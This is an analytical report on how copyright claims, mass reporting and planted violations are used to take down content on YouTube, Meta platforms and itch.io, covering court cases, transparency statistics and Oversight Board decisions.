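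Phoenix New Times' *Federal Indictment Alleges “YouTube Thieves” Scammed Music Artists* describes a Twitter account that began naming the two men as content thieves in January 2018 and posted 342 tweets over nearly four years. It also quotes an email from Teran to a royalties company about someone who claimed rights to some of the music. Teran refused to share any revenue with him, said that MediaMuv had contracts, and offered to continue the discussion before a federal judge. Asking to see the contracts and then calling the musicians named in them would have tested Teran's claim better than waiting for one side to back down.

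A federal grand jury indicted the men in November 2021 on 30 counts. Batista pleaded guilty to conspiracy and wire fraud in April 2022. Teran pleaded guilty to the same charges and money laundering in February 2023, and on 26 June a judge sentenced him to 70 months in prison, according to the IRS's *MediaMuv L.L.C. principal guilty of stealing millions in music royalties* (2023). Batista, whom TorrentFreak describes as the leader, received 46 months a few weeks later. The IRS calls the scheme one of the largest music-royalty frauds ever. Hundreds of artists came forward after the prosecution. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Copyright ID Scammers Must Pay Artists $3.3m Restitution* reports that the court ordered the men to repay $3.3 million, about a seventh of what they had taken.

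The prosecutors used ordinary fraud law. A Content ID claim is not a DMCA notice, so the claimant doesn't make the sworn statement that section 512 requires, and the victim can't easily rely on section 512(f). But royalty payments leave bank records, which are much better evidence of intent than a false name on a form.

### Why so few uploaders dispute a claim

In 2025 Content ID produced 2,502,941,368 claims, 14% more than in 2024. TorrentFreak's summary of YouTube's latest transparency report gives these further figures:

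- Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 claims, or 0.51%.
- They won 67.42% of those disputes, down from 70% in 2024.
- When the claimant rejected a dispute and the uploader appealed, the uploader won 75% of the time.
- In 10,698 cases the uploader persisted until YouTube restored the video and left the claimant to go to court. Fewer than 1% of these led to a lawsuit.

Two posts on Kluwer Copyright Blog drew different conclusions from YouTube's first set of figures, for the first half of 2021. *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* cited the 3.7 million disputes as proof that overblocking, the blocking of lawful material, is real. *YouTube's First Copyright Transparency Report 2021* (2022) accepted this in theory but argued that the rate of unjustified actions appeared low. Neither the first post's count nor the second's percentage measures how many claims are wrong.

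YouTube's figures are compatible with very different error rates because they don't show how often uploaders who receive a wrong claim dispute it. In 2025, uploaders won disputes over about 0.35% of all claims. Suppose all of those claims were wrong. If half of the uploaders who received a wrong claim disputed it and won, about 0.7% of all claims were wrong. If only one in twenty did, the share was about 7%, or some 170 million claims.

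Many uploaders probably don't dispute false claims. Most claims take the income and leave the video up, so a hobbyist who earns nothing from a video loses nothing. Uploaders who are in the right can also lose more by pursuing a dispute than by giving in. The claimant judges the dispute first and has 30 days to answer. If the claimant upholds the claim, the uploader can appeal, and the claimant then has seven days to release the claim or file a formal removal request, which can take the video down and put a strike on the channel. The claimant may schedule the removal a week ahead, which gives the uploader time to cancel the appeal and avoid the strike, but the claim then stays.

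YouTube reports that from July to December 2023, claimants rejected about 1.4 million disputes, and uploaders did not appeal in 94% of those cases. The appeals that went ahead succeeded 54% of the time, a figure that includes appeals by uploaders of blocked videos who had skipped the initial dispute. Some of the uploaders who gave up would probably have won, though at a rate below 54% if those with the best cases were the most willing to appeal. Writing about the 2021 figures, EFF said that users have neither the time nor the money to lobby YouTube for improvements, and no comparable site to move to.

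This doesn't make the undisputed claims false, though. Many of them must involve uploaders who knowingly used a well-known song. The disputes that uploaders win are also weak evidence of false claims, because YouTube counts a dispute as successful if the claimant doesn't reply in time. A large label might let a claim on a video with 40 views lapse because checking it would cost more than the video earns. Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube's Copyright Transparency Report* doubts that a 30-day wait should be described as an outcome in the uploader's favour. A claimant who doesn't sue over one video may only have decided that a lawsuit is too expensive.

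Rights holders can also make claims by hand when the software misses something. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* gives a dispute rate of 1.13% for these manual claims and 0.54% for automatic ones. The higher rate may mean that manual claims are less accurate, but they also concern harder cases, such as a few seconds of a song, where an uploader has more reason to argue fair use.

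### The open web form and the restricted tools

Anyone can ask YouTube to remove a video through its public web form, and 295,531 rights holders did so in 2025. Only 7,626 rights holders had access to Content ID, and 4,454 of them used it. YouTube justifies restricting access to Content ID by pointing to abuse of the web form. Its figures for the second half of 2023 compare the form with two limited-access removal tools: the Copyright Match Tool, which finds re-uploaded videos, and the Enterprise Webform, for rights holders that YouTube has approved.

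| Removal tool | Rejected as abuse | Rejected as invalid | Video removed | Removals met with a counter-notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public web form | 6.17% | 6.48% | 86.30% | 7.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool | 0.96% | 4.04% | 94.93% | 1.8% |
| Enterprise Webform | 0.00% | 1.34% | 98.60% | 1.5% |

YouTube labels a request "abuse" when its reviewers judge it to be a deliberate and probably false claim of ownership. An "invalid" request is usually a misunderstanding, such as a trademark complaint sent through the copyright form. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog, the abuse rate in early 2021 was 8.6% for the web form and 0.0% for the Enterprise Webform. In 2025 the web form's rate was still above 6%, and uploaders filed about 267,000 counter-notices, contesting 9.9% of its removals.

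The restricted tools very likely attract fewer liars, because YouTube checks applicants and can revoke a company's access for lying. But the abuse rate counts only the requests that YouTube recognised as abuse and refused, so even a rate of 0.00% could leave out false requests that fooled the reviewers. An approved company may find it easier to fool them.

The table also leaves out Content ID, for which YouTube gives no abuse rate, and doesn't show how many videos each mistake affects. YouTube warns that a bad web form notice affects one video or a handful, while one bad reference file can affect thousands. Active Content ID members made an average of about 560,000 claims each in 2025. One dishonest member, or one dishonest client of a member, can do more damage than many false notices while the abuse rate stays close to zero, as in the case of MediaMuv.

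Restricting access therefore reduces the number of false claims but increases the amount each successful false claimant can take. It also excludes honest musicians, who may then not notice that someone else is collecting their money. YouTube could verify song ownership when a client joins an intermediary. That would have been the easiest point at which to stop MediaMuv, and it would not require examining 2.5 billion claims.

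YouTube is stricter with people who object to a removal than with people who request one. In the second half of 2023, it removed the video in response to 86% of web form requests, but forwarded only 21.4% of counter-notices to the claimant. It rejects a counter-notice that lacks a legally required detail or doesn't clearly explain why the uploader has the right to use the material. Many counter-notices are hopeless, such as those saying that the uploader credited the owner. Still, an honest uploader has to make an argument, while someone who lies on the web form only has to fill it in correctly.

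### Christopher Brady and the third strike

A removal through the web form can also bring an uploader closer to losing their whole channel under YouTube's three-strikes policy. In August 2019 YouTube sued Christopher Brady of Omaha, Nebraska, accusing him of using this policy for extortion.

In January 2019, according to YouTube's *Complaint for Violation of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (2019), Brady used several false identities to report two videos from each of two Minecraft YouTubers. He claimed to have created the videos and supplied links to other copies of them as proof. YouTube removed the videos and gave both channels strikes. Brady then anonymously asked one channel owner for $150 through PayPal or $75 in bitcoin, and the other for $300 through PayPal or $200 in bitcoin. He said he would withdraw the notices if they paid, and would otherwise send more and end their channels.

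The ransoms were low enough to tempt people to pay. Both targets could have sent counter-notices, but they would have had to give their names and home addresses to an anonymous blackmailer and then wait for the videos to come back. They went public instead. YouTube admits it did not know about the fraud until then, and says it investigated at once, restored the videos and removed the strikes. The two channels had about 60,000 and 10,000 subscribers. It is unclear whether a YouTuber with 50 subscribers would have got anyone's attention.

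Between 29 June and 3 July Brady sent four notices against a third target, another Minecraft channel whose owner he appeared to be quarrelling with on Twitter. This owner did use the formal procedure, sending a counter-notice on 4 July. On 10 July the owner announced that someone had swatted him that day. YouTube inferred from the timing that Brady had sent the notices to get the owner's address and had then made the swatting call, but its complaint contained no direct proof that he made the call.

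YouTube traced at least 15 online identities to Brady and counted at least two dozen false notices. He settled YouTube's lawsuit within two months. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Settles Lawsuit With Alleged DMCA Extortion Scammer for $25,000* reports a $25,000 payment and a public apology. According to EFF (2019), he admitted to sending dozens of false takedown notices, and YouTube said it would donate the money to a non-profit.

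The case hinged on section 512(f), as Techdirt's *Guy Who Tried To Extort YouTubers With Bogus DMCA Takedowns* (2019) notes, but the parties settled, so no court ruled on that section. The evidence against Brady was unusually strong because he offered to withdraw copyright claims for $75, which left little doubt that he knew they were false. Connecting 15 identities to one person in Omaha also required YouTube's records. Google's later suit against the T-shirt sellers depended on the same kind of access to records.

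YouTube could make this kind of extortion less effective by delaying the strike until the time for a counter-notice has passed. The drawback is that real infringers could keep uploading for a little longer.

### Backdated videos in Meta's Rights Manager

Rights Manager is Meta's equivalent of Content ID. According to Vondran Legal, a law firm that advises on it, Meta turns down many applicants and has never published a full list of its conditions for access. The firm also stresses that Rights Manager detects matching content but does not settle ownership disputes.

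In 2026, several lawsuits in India alleged that scammers had used a flaw in Facebook's feature for editing posts to make stolen videos look older than they were, according to RightsTech's *Copyright Scammers Weaponized Meta’s Rights Manager with Backdating Exploit* (2026), which summarises a TorrentFreak report. Because whoever posted a video first has the better case for owning it, the scammers could then allegedly claim the videos through Rights Manager, collect the income and put strikes on the creators' accounts. The plaintiffs want Meta to close the loophole. The number of creators affected is unclear.

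If the account is accurate, the software again matched the right videos, but the date check failed. MediaMuv mostly avoided rivals by choosing songs that nobody had claimed, but a scammer with a false date can take a video from an owner who is already using it and make that owner look like the thief. YouTube lists the "backdater" as one of four common kinds of abuser, along with impersonators, competitors and people trying to remove criticism.

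Backdated posts on Facebook should be easier to detect than the backdated websites in the complaints to Google. Google has to judge a date on a site that a stranger controls, whereas Meta stores both videos and should have a record of when each was uploaded. It could use the upload time and ignore the date on the post.

Meta may also make mistakes when it decides ownership disputes itself. In a separate complaint reported by TorrentFreak, the plaintiffs say Meta repeatedly and without explanation ruled against them in such a dispute, in favor of an account with millions of followers. They say this stopped them from using Rights Manager to find other copies of their own videos. These allegations also come from only one side. YouTube avoids this mistake by refusing to decide who owns a work, but it leaves the first decision on a dispute to the claimant.

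False claimants can also use the kind of backdated websites that fooled Google to get videos removed, without any matching tool. Citizen Lab's *Inside the Fake Copyright Racket Silencing News Outlets* (2026) quotes Alberto Fittarelli, a senior researcher at the Canadian institute, on false copyright reports against videos by journalists and civil society groups. He calls such attacks "virtually invisible", unlike a flood of comments from bots. People who can't find a video can't tell that it was removed.

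### Copyright strikes for hire

In the autumn of 2026 a bookseller in Miami sued over copyright strikes that a competitor had allegedly paid for. Van der Sar, in *Copyright-Strike-for-Hire*, believes this is the first American lawsuit against a seller of takedowns and account suspensions. The plaintiff publishes photo books about dog breeds under the name The Dog Book for $120 each, and one defendant, Remus Collection, sells dog books at the same price. The defendants have not yet appeared in court, and no court has tested the claims.

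According to the complaint, Remus accused The Dog Book of copyright infringement in August, and people at Remus then asked their followers to report The Dog Book to Instagram as a scam. Instagram suspended The Dog Book's account on 7 September. The next day, Remus's lawyer agreed that Remus would stop making the accusation, but The Dog Book says its replacement accounts were taken down too.

In early October Meta received six copyright notices against dog pictures that The Dog Book had posted on Instagram. Meta acted on the notices even though they named the company itself as the owner of the pictures.

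Meta may have seen nothing odd in a complaint that named the same company on both sides, because businesses often have to report impostors who copy their name and pictures, and those genuine complaints do the same. The Dog Book had recently opened new accounts, which could have made it look even more like an impostor. But Meta could have settled the question by writing to a contact address it had on file before the dispute, much as Google could have by writing to Investigate Europe.

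In mid-October a man contacted The Dog Book and said he had caused the strikes. He said a client was paying him $1,000 to get the company's Facebook and Instagram accounts banned. He proposed that The Dog Book take its own pages offline for 30 hours so that he could show the client they were gone, collect his fee and then withdraw the strikes. The company took the pages down at least once, over a weekend, but restored them after about 18 hours. The man complained that he had not been paid and threatened to take down the Instagram account.

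The Dog Book also asked him whether the client was Remus and its principals, and he said yes. This is rather weak evidence, because the company suggested the names, and the man hoped to profit from the conversation and had just offered to deceive his own client. He also forwarded messages, supposedly from the client, saying the payment was for a permanent ban. These could be more useful if the court can establish who wrote them, though payment records would be better still.

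The Dog Book puts its losses at more than $600,000 and is suing for misrepresentation under the DMCA, false advertising and defamation, among other things. Whoever sent the notices in The Dog Book's name must have known they were impersonating it, so that part of the claim over the notices looks fairly simple. It will be harder to show that Remus paid for them. Brady sent his notices himself, and YouTube could trace them to him. But a client who hires a contractor never fills in Meta's form, so even a thorough identity check of the sender would lead only to the contractor.

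## Mass reporting and planted violations on Facebook and Instagram

Anyone can use the ordinary report button on Facebook and Instagram to accuse an account of spam, impersonation or hate. They don't have to swear to anything, or claim to own something as the sender of a copyright notice does. In mass reporting, people work together to send many complaints about one target in the hope that Meta will remove it. Others try to get a target removed by planting a violation for Meta to find.

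### Organised reporting in Pakistan and Vietnam

On 31 August 2020 Facebook suspended 453 accounts, 103 Pages, 78 Groups and 107 Instagram accounts that it traced to people in Pakistan. Three days earlier it had shared part of the network with Stanford researchers, who published their findings in the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Reporting for Duty*. Since May, the network had urged users to report accounts it considered critical of Islam or of Pakistan's government and military. It also targeted some members of the Ahmadi religious minority.

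About 70,000 accounts followed at least one of the Pages, and the Groups had 1.1 million members. These figures measure the network's potential reach, not how many people reported anyone. The network claimed more than 200 successes, but the researchers could not confirm that reporting had caused those accounts to disappear. Some of the accounts had deliberately insulting fake names, which clearly broke Facebook's identity rules, and Facebook might have removed them after a single complaint from someone with no grudge. A report can be accurate even if its sender only wants to silence a critic, so the claimed successes can't all be counted as false reports that worked.

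Facebook suspended the network for "coordinated inauthentic behavior", its term for groups of accounts that work together to mislead people about who they are. In December 2021 Meta, as the company was now called, announced a separate policy on mass reporting. Nathaniel Gleicher, its head of security policy, said in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report* that Meta would remove networks of people who mass-report an account or a post "to get it incorrectly taken down". He announced that Meta had removed one such network in Vietnam, whose members had filed hundreds of false complaints, and in some cases thousands, against activists and other critics of the Vietnamese government. Gleicher gave no figure for how many complaints had succeeded.

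The Vietnamese network relied mainly on authentic and duplicate accounts. A search for fake accounts would have missed the authentic ones, because they belonged to real people making false reports. According to Engadget's *Facebook details its takedown of a mass-harassment network*, members also copied a target's profile and then reported the real person as the impostor. Meta's software detected and disabled some of the copies automatically. Comparing the age and past posts of the two accounts would usually show which was the original, but it could mislead when the real owner has just had to open a new account, as The Dog Book had.

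### Suspending accounts in order to sell them

Some people get accounts suspended for money. *The Insta-mafia* (Kayser-Bril, 2021), an investigation for the non-profit AlgorithmWatch, describes a few dozen teenagers, apparently mostly in Iraq and Saudi Arabia, who boasted about getting Instagram users suspended. One of them could send hundreds of reports against the same person. A 16-year-old in the group told AlgorithmWatch that after a suspension he would write to Facebook and claim to own the account. Facebook asked him for a photograph of himself and then gave him the account. He sold the accounts for $20 to $50 each.

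The photograph showed that a real person was writing, but apparently nobody checked whether he had built up the account. The man who approached The Dog Book said a client was paying him. These teenagers didn't need a client because they could sell what they took, so anyone with enough followers could become a target, even someone with no enemies.

The boy may have exaggerated, but AlgorithmWatch identified one target before her account disappeared. It found the username of a Dutch teenager, whom it calls Emma, in the group's Telegram chat and contacted her. Two days after they talked, her account with more than 20,000 followers was gone, and it was still unavailable two months later. Facebook never confirmed the cause, but the sequence is better evidence of an attack than a victim's guess after the event. People had reported Emma five or six times in the previous two years, and she had always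 got her account back. One of them had accused her of impersonating someone else, but she posted so many selfies that a look at her page should have settled that complaint.

Kayser-Bril also found a group in Pakistan that gave its users lists of people to report. He counted about 400 targets in forty countries, including Ahmadis, Baloch and Pashtun separatists, atheists, feminists and journalists. The lists do not show whether the group succeeded in silencing them. One target, an atheist in Belfast, could not tell whether the group had ever attacked him, because Facebook does not tell people about reports against them. AlgorithmWatch also surveyed 75 Facebook users in Great Britain, and 21 said Facebook had blocked or suspended them. The sample was not representative, and some of the 21 may have broken the rules. Kayser-Bril thinks mass reporting probably affects thousands of Europeans but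 is less widespread than insults and other forms of harassment.

Every victim of mass reporting AlgorithmWatch interviewed called the appeals process illusory. Trista Hendren, who publishes feminist books in Norway, said that only personal contact with Facebook employees had got a post or an account restored. Emma once switched her profile to a business account just to reach someone at the company. EU law has since given users in Europe stronger rights of appeal.

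### Does the number of reports matter?

Instagram says in its help pages that the number of reports does not determine whether something is removed. Facebook told AlgorithmWatch that it had "invested significantly" in technology to detect coordinated and automated reporting. But Kayser-Bril writes that Facebook suspends an account after receiving several reports of certain kinds. The teenagers clearly believed that volume worked, and they succeeded often enough to make a business of it, though neither they nor their victims could see how Facebook reached its decisions.

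Both accounts could be partly right. The number of reports may affect whether or how soon Meta reviews an account, even if it applies the same rules to everyone. Each additional review is also another chance to make a mistake. Suppose a reviewer wrongly suspends an innocent account once in every 100 reviews. If 100 reports led to 100 separate reviews with independent errors, the chance of at least one wrongful suspension would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, compared with 1% if Meta combined the reports into a single review. The risk therefore depends largely on how Meta groups reports, which Instagram did not explain in its statement.

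Reports may also have milder effects than removal. Kayser-Bril describes an Instagram user's experiment in which her posts stopped appearing in the app's "explore" tab after someone reported her. An online marketer told AlgorithmWatch that a Facebook representative had confirmed that the company may show posts from frequently reported accounts to fewer people. One test and a second-hand remark are weak evidence, but Instagram's statement does not contradict them because it is only about removal.

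Meta's automatic systems have also acted on high activity alone, without any reports. On 17 October 2026, during a weekend of nationwide protests against some of President Trump's policies, Meta temporarily deactivated the Instagram account of No Kings, the movement behind the protests. Meta spokesman Andy Stone blamed automated systems that had reacted to very frequent posts, shares or comments, according to The Korea Times' *Meta's board signals 'recurring' failures in election content moderation* (2026). The National's *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (2026) quotes him as saying that the spike was mainly in the account's "reading" behaviour. Critics suspected Meta of suppressing the movement, but Meta called the action an error and apologised. Neither of Stone's explanations involves forbidden content, and there is no sign that an outsider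 triggered the system.

The Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta created to review its moderation decisions, said that No Kings should have been in cross-check, a Meta programme that gives selected accounts extra review. The Board thought the extra review would probably have prevented the mistake.

Two reports can be enough to get an account disabled if it really has broken a rule. The Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) concerns an Instagram account that Meta permanently disabled in February 2026. Its profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation, and its name contained a racial slur. Two users reported the account for hateful conduct, and a human reviewer found that the picture broke Meta's rules. The owner did not appeal.

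Meta can also overlook a serious complaint. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) describes a man with more than 70,000 Instagram followers who posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not promptly review either image. It acted on the threats only after employees the journalist knew had twice passed on her complaints.

This evidence suggests that a violation a reviewer will recognise matters more than how many people report the account. Someone who wants an innocent account banned can keep reporting it and hope for a mistake, or can plant a violation.

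### Five suspensions in Bangladesh

Five journalists and activists in Bangladesh lost their Facebook accounts on 21 and 22 May 2026. All five had just received Messenger messages from strangers, who then unsent them. Dismislab, a Bangladeshi disinformation research group, published their stories in July in its investigation *Send. Unsent. Suspended*.

Meta told three of the five that they had broken its rules on adult sexual solicitation. It accused the journalist Qadaruddin Shishir of human exploitation, and the activist Md Saifullah never learned the reason. Zayan Ahmed Rony, an activist in Chattogram, read enough of one message to see that it was sexual. He and Saifullah say they did not reply. Another activist, Kazi Majharul Islam, lost his account within two or three minutes.

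Dismislab suspects that politically motivated people planted the messages so that Meta would punish the recipients. The timing supports this, and so does the case of the journalist Zyma Islam. The profile that had contacted her in May wrote to her again on 30 June, and Meta suspended her account again shortly afterwards. A second suspension after a message from the same profile is hard to explain as a coincidence. Dismislab also found about a dozen online tutorials that claimed to show how to get accounts suspended through Messenger, and they closely resembled what the five people had described. One had a Vietnamese title, so the problem may not be confined to Bangladesh.

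Dismislab could not determine whether Meta suspended the accounts because someone reported the messages, or whether AI played a part in the decisions, but it concludes that the evidence points to an automated system. The speed of the suspensions makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. The attackers might also have sent ordinary false reports at the same time, and those could have triggered the suspensions. It is also unclear how often such attacks fail, because people who received similar messages and kept their accounts had little reason to come forward.

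Meta did not respond when Dismislab asked whether it knew of the apparent abuse, how it detects attempts to exploit its enforcement systems, and whether it planned to address the problem.

It is also uncertain who was behind the messages. On 25 May a Facebook network called Crack Platoon Bangladesh Cyberforce claimed responsibility for a wider campaign against accounts that it accused of insulting the country's founder and its war of independence. The network had a motive, as it supports the Awami League, which lost power in the mass uprising of 2024. Dismislab had also previously linked some of its members to a campaign of negative reviews against the pages of news organisations and critics. But the network has boasted since March 2025 of disabling opponents' accounts, and Dismislab could not verify this latest claim.

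If the messages did set off the suspensions, Meta punished people for what others had written. This could happen under its policy on human exploitation, which states, "We may remove accounts based on their interactions with other violating accounts." The rule makes sense against traffickers, who may do business in private messages, but people can't choose who writes to them. Meta also told the Oversight Board that a single violation involving human exploitation can be enough to end an account, so a person framed for one may lose their account without ever having received a strike.

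The recipients could hardly prove who wrote the messages, which had vanished before they could save them, but Meta should have been able to find out. If Meta still had a message, it could see which account had sent it, and without the message it had little basis for a suspension. Meta could count a forbidden message against only the sender unless the recipient replied with something that also broke the rules. That would make it harder to catch traffickers who only read messages, but it would protect people who merely opened one.

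Zyma Islam recovered her account on 10 July, ten days after the second message. Rony briefly got his back and then lost it, even though he had Meta's paid verified status. He says he cannot recover the photos and videos he posted during the uprising. Majharul Islam appealed but was still waiting when Dismislab published its investigation. He says he does not have the time to build another audience.

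Someone who breaks into an account can plant a violation more directly. Denver7's *Meta promised more transparency after Oversight Board criticism* reports on Lauren Anderson, a Colorado professor who woke up to an email about a login to her Facebook account from New York. Within hours, Meta had permanently disabled the account. Her husband downloaded the account data and found logins from unfamiliar addresses and evidence suggesting that someone had uploaded illegal images. Anderson says she had at one point earned more than $5,000 a month from social media, and that Meta rejected her appeal almost immediately. Meta did not respond to Denver7, so this is only her side of the story. The intruder may have wanted to use the account rather than get it disabled.

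The login evidence should have helped her. Meta (2026) says its new AI enforcement prevented one account takeover by noticing a login from a new location, a changed password and profile edits. The same kind of evidence could count in an owner's favour when illegal images appear right after a strange login.

### What Meta's error rates measure

In the same announcement, from March 2026, Meta says that in early tests its AI systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with an error rate more than 60% lower. Two months later, Meta cited its rules on adult solicitation against three of the five people in Bangladesh. Meta also says in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it compares the AI's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers and deploys a system only after it consistently outperforms current methods.

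Meta does not explain in either text how it calculates the rate of mistakes. If the rate is the share of removals that are wrong, the number of people wrongly penalised would fall by much less than 60%. Suppose the review teams removed 1,000 items, 100 of them by mistake. An AI system that caught twice as many real violations would correctly remove 1,800. If 4% of its removals were wrong instead of 10%, it would also remove 75 items by mistake, which is only a quarter fewer than the review teams did, even though the rate would have fallen by 60%.

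In its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta put the precision of its moderation as a whole, meaning the share of removals that were correct, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. About one removal in ten was therefore a mistake. Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything users posted. But users posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, and even 0.01% of 200 billion would be 20 million wrongful removals.

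An average can also hide a short period with many mistakes. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), a bug more than doubled the number of wrongful removals for "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. Meta says its mistake rate was otherwise consistent with the previous quarter.

Deliberate framing is even harder to detect from an average error rate. Meta's error rate is the chance that a removal picked at random was a mistake. Someone who wants to frame an activist looks for a situation that the system gets wrong and recreates it for that activist. A system might be wrong about only one message in a million, but if anyone can send that message to anyone else, the low error rate doesn't protect the recipient.

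Meta may not count a successful framing as a mistake. It measures precision by having people label samples, and sometimes two people label the same sample and a third settles any disagreement. A labeller who saw a planted message offering sex for money would rightly conclude that it broke the rules, and would record the removal as correct unless they also asked who had sent it. The comparison with experienced reviewers would have the same weakness if the reviewers and the software looked only at the text.

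Academic work on manipulating moderation software mostly covers ways to make it misjudge text. *A Critical Reflection on the Use of Toxicity Detection Algorithms* (Warner, Strohmayer and colleagues, 2024) describes people feeding a model so much misleading data that it mistakes harmless speech for abuse, and altering abusive text so that a model passes it as harmless. With a planted message, the software can judge the text correctly and Meta can still punish the wrong person. A more sensitive detector might help the attacker, because it would be less likely to miss the planted text.

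Meta's precision figures also count pieces of content rather than accounts, so losing one post and losing twenty years of posts may look much the same in them. Meta says the figures cover most, but not yet all, of its enforcement actions.

This evidence doesn't disprove Meta's claim. If the early test results hold up in wider use, AI enforcement could spare many users from honest mistakes, and most users will never have anyone try to frame them. The Bangladesh investigation doesn't show that the AI performs badly, because Dismislab could not establish that the AI was involved. To test how its systems handle planted evidence, Meta could send forbidden messages to the inboxes of test accounts and publish how often the recipient was blamed.

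### The Oversight Board on disabled accounts

In June 2026, the Oversight Board decided the case of the man who had posted the bullseye images, its first decision on a permanently disabled account. It upheld the ban because it found the threats credible and because the man had ignored repeated warnings. Meta had already restricted his account ten times, seven of them for 30 days. But the Board stressed that its decision was not a "blanket endorsement" of how Meta bans accounts, and it criticised both Meta's rules and its appeals process.

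Meta can permanently disable an account in two ways. Under the strikes system, penalties increase until the account reaches the limit. Under what the Board calls the "one and done" approach, Meta disables an account for one sufficiently serious violation. The Board found it hard to tell from Meta's public rules where one system ends and the other begins. Some of the rules also contradict each other, with one page saying that users may lose the ability to create content for 30 days after five strikes and another saying only after ten.

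The Board also found that Meta's reviewers have no clear framework for deciding when a violation is serious enough for an immediate ban. Meta told the Board that reviewers consider factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which the Board called extremely broad. Two reviewers could reach different conclusions about the same account.

Instagram has hardly any penalties between a warning and a permanent ban. Meta told the Board that it does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts that break its rules and only stops them from broadcasting live. The Board doubted this was effective, because only users with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live and many of them never do. It suggested making an account read-only for a set period, or suspending it for a limited time when there are mitigating circumstances.

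A temporary penalty would especially help someone who had been framed, because Meta would have time to find out who planted the material before the owner permanently lost the account. The drawback is that real offenders would get the same chance to return. In the bullseye case, the journalist had already waited too long for Meta to act. But Meta can immediately stop an account from posting threats and decide later whether to delete it.

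More than 750 people and organisations sent the Board comments that met its terms. Many said Meta had disabled their accounts for child sexual exploitation content even though they had never posted any. Others said strangers had taken over their accounts before the ban. Some had opened new accounts just to pay for Meta's verified status, which promises round-the-clock support, and still got no meaningful help. The Board did not investigate the individual complaints, and people Meta banned for good reason may also claim to be innocent.

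The Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani organisation affected by Meta's decisions through its work with journalists, submitted a comment titled *Board to Review for First Time Meta Approach to Disabling Accounts* (2026). It says that Meta frequently and wrongly penalises journalists and human rights defenders over child abuse material, violence or encouraging self-harm, but gives no numbers. Some of these cases could be Meta's own mistakes and others the result of false reports. The targets often cannot tell which, because Meta does not explain its decision.

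Many commenters said that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. The Board calls this evidence anecdotal, but it warns that an appeal is not effective if Meta only repeats the same automated process. Software that flagged the recipient of a planted message would probably do so again. The Board therefore wants users to be able to explain their appeals in writing. Someone in the position of the five Bangladeshis could then say that a stranger sent the message, which is their only defence. The Board also wants Meta to prioritise human review in borderline cases.

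Meta says that people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Anderson describes an almost immediate rejection, which is hard to reconcile with that unless a person gets involved only at a later stage. She says she has not been able to speak to a human about her case.

Denver7 also reports that, in response to a recommendation that someone other than the original reviewer decide appeals, Meta said extending this to more of its processes could create "increased operational burden" and technical challenges. Denver7 presents the recommendation as part of the June decision, but it probably dates from an earlier case, because the Board treated the June case as a pilot and made no formal recommendations in it.

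The Board set out principles for Meta and other platforms, including that they should publish how many accounts they disable, under which rule and in which region. With these figures, a researcher might notice a sudden rise in bans for sexual solicitation in one country and ask what caused it. The Board also wants users who have lost an account to still be able to see the reasons for the decision and a record of their past violations.

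The Board cannot help most of these users itself, because its current charter does not let it take appeals from people who have lost their accounts. It considered the bullseye case only because Meta had referred it. It expects to make formal recommendations in later cases about accounts. In December it took up the case of the Romanian profile, which Meta had also referred. But two users had reported that profile for a violation that a human reviewer confirmed, and its owner never appealed, so the case is unlikely to test what Meta does when somebody else has planted the evidence.

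## The phishing report that took itch.io offline

A ban on Facebook or Instagram mostly harms the account's owner, but when a domain registrar disables a domain, every page under that name goes offline. In December 2024, a registrar disabled the domain of itch.io, a website where independent developers sell video games, after a complaint about a single fan page. The site offers more than 200,000 games, according to Slashdot's *Protecting 'Funko' Brand, AI-Powered 'BrandShield' Knocks Offline After Questionable Registrar Communications*.

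### What a registrar controls

To open itch.io, a browser needs the numerical address of the server behind the name, which it gets from the domain name system (DNS). Each ending, such as .io or .net, has a registry that keeps the master list of names. Registrars sell the names to the public and tell the registry which servers hold the address for each one. The site's pages are on other servers, which usually belong to a hosting company.

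A site's owner, and often its hosting company, can delete a single page, but a registrar has no access to the pages. It can ask its customer to act, or it can put the whole domain on hold. Ullrich (2024), in *Overlooked Domain Name Resiliency Issues*, explains that the "clientHold" status tells the registry not to activate a domain, so the name no longer leads anywhere. Email and anything else that relies on the name can also stop working.

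itch.io's servers kept running during its outage. Techdirt's *IP Slapstick* notes that people could still reach the site by typing its numerical address, but few customers would have known it.

### From the fan page to the outage

An itch.io user had made a page about Funko Fusion, a video game based on the toy company Funko's collectible figures. The page linked to the game's official site and showed screenshots, according to itch.io's founder, Leaf Corcoran, whose account appears in Video Games Chronicle's *Funko and BrandShield say it wasn’t their fault itch.io was taken offline* (2024). Funko used BrandShield, a company whose AI-driven software searches the web for misuse of clients' brands. Around 2 or 3 December, BrandShield reported the page to itch.io's host, Linode, and its registrar, iwantmyname. Corcoran says the reports alleged "fraud and phishing". Phishing means tricking people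 into handing over passwords or payment details, typically on a page that imitates a company they trust.

Corcoran removed the page and disabled the user's account. itch.io later explained, in a post quoted by PC Gamer's *Indie games site Itch.io temporarily taken down by Funko*, that it is "not worth fighting stuff like that". Corcoran told both companies what he had done. Linode confirmed the removal and closed the case. iwantmyname never replied, and Corcoran says it sent no further warning.

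The site went offline at about 2 a.m. Eastern time on Monday 9 December, according to *Itch.io went offline due to a ‘trash AI-powered’ phishing report* (Warren, 2024). Corcoran received an automatic alert, looked for a fault and found that the domain's status in iwantmyname's control panel had changed to "serverHold". He wrote to the registrar's abuse and support addresses. Nobody answered, probably because of the hour, so he complained on social media.

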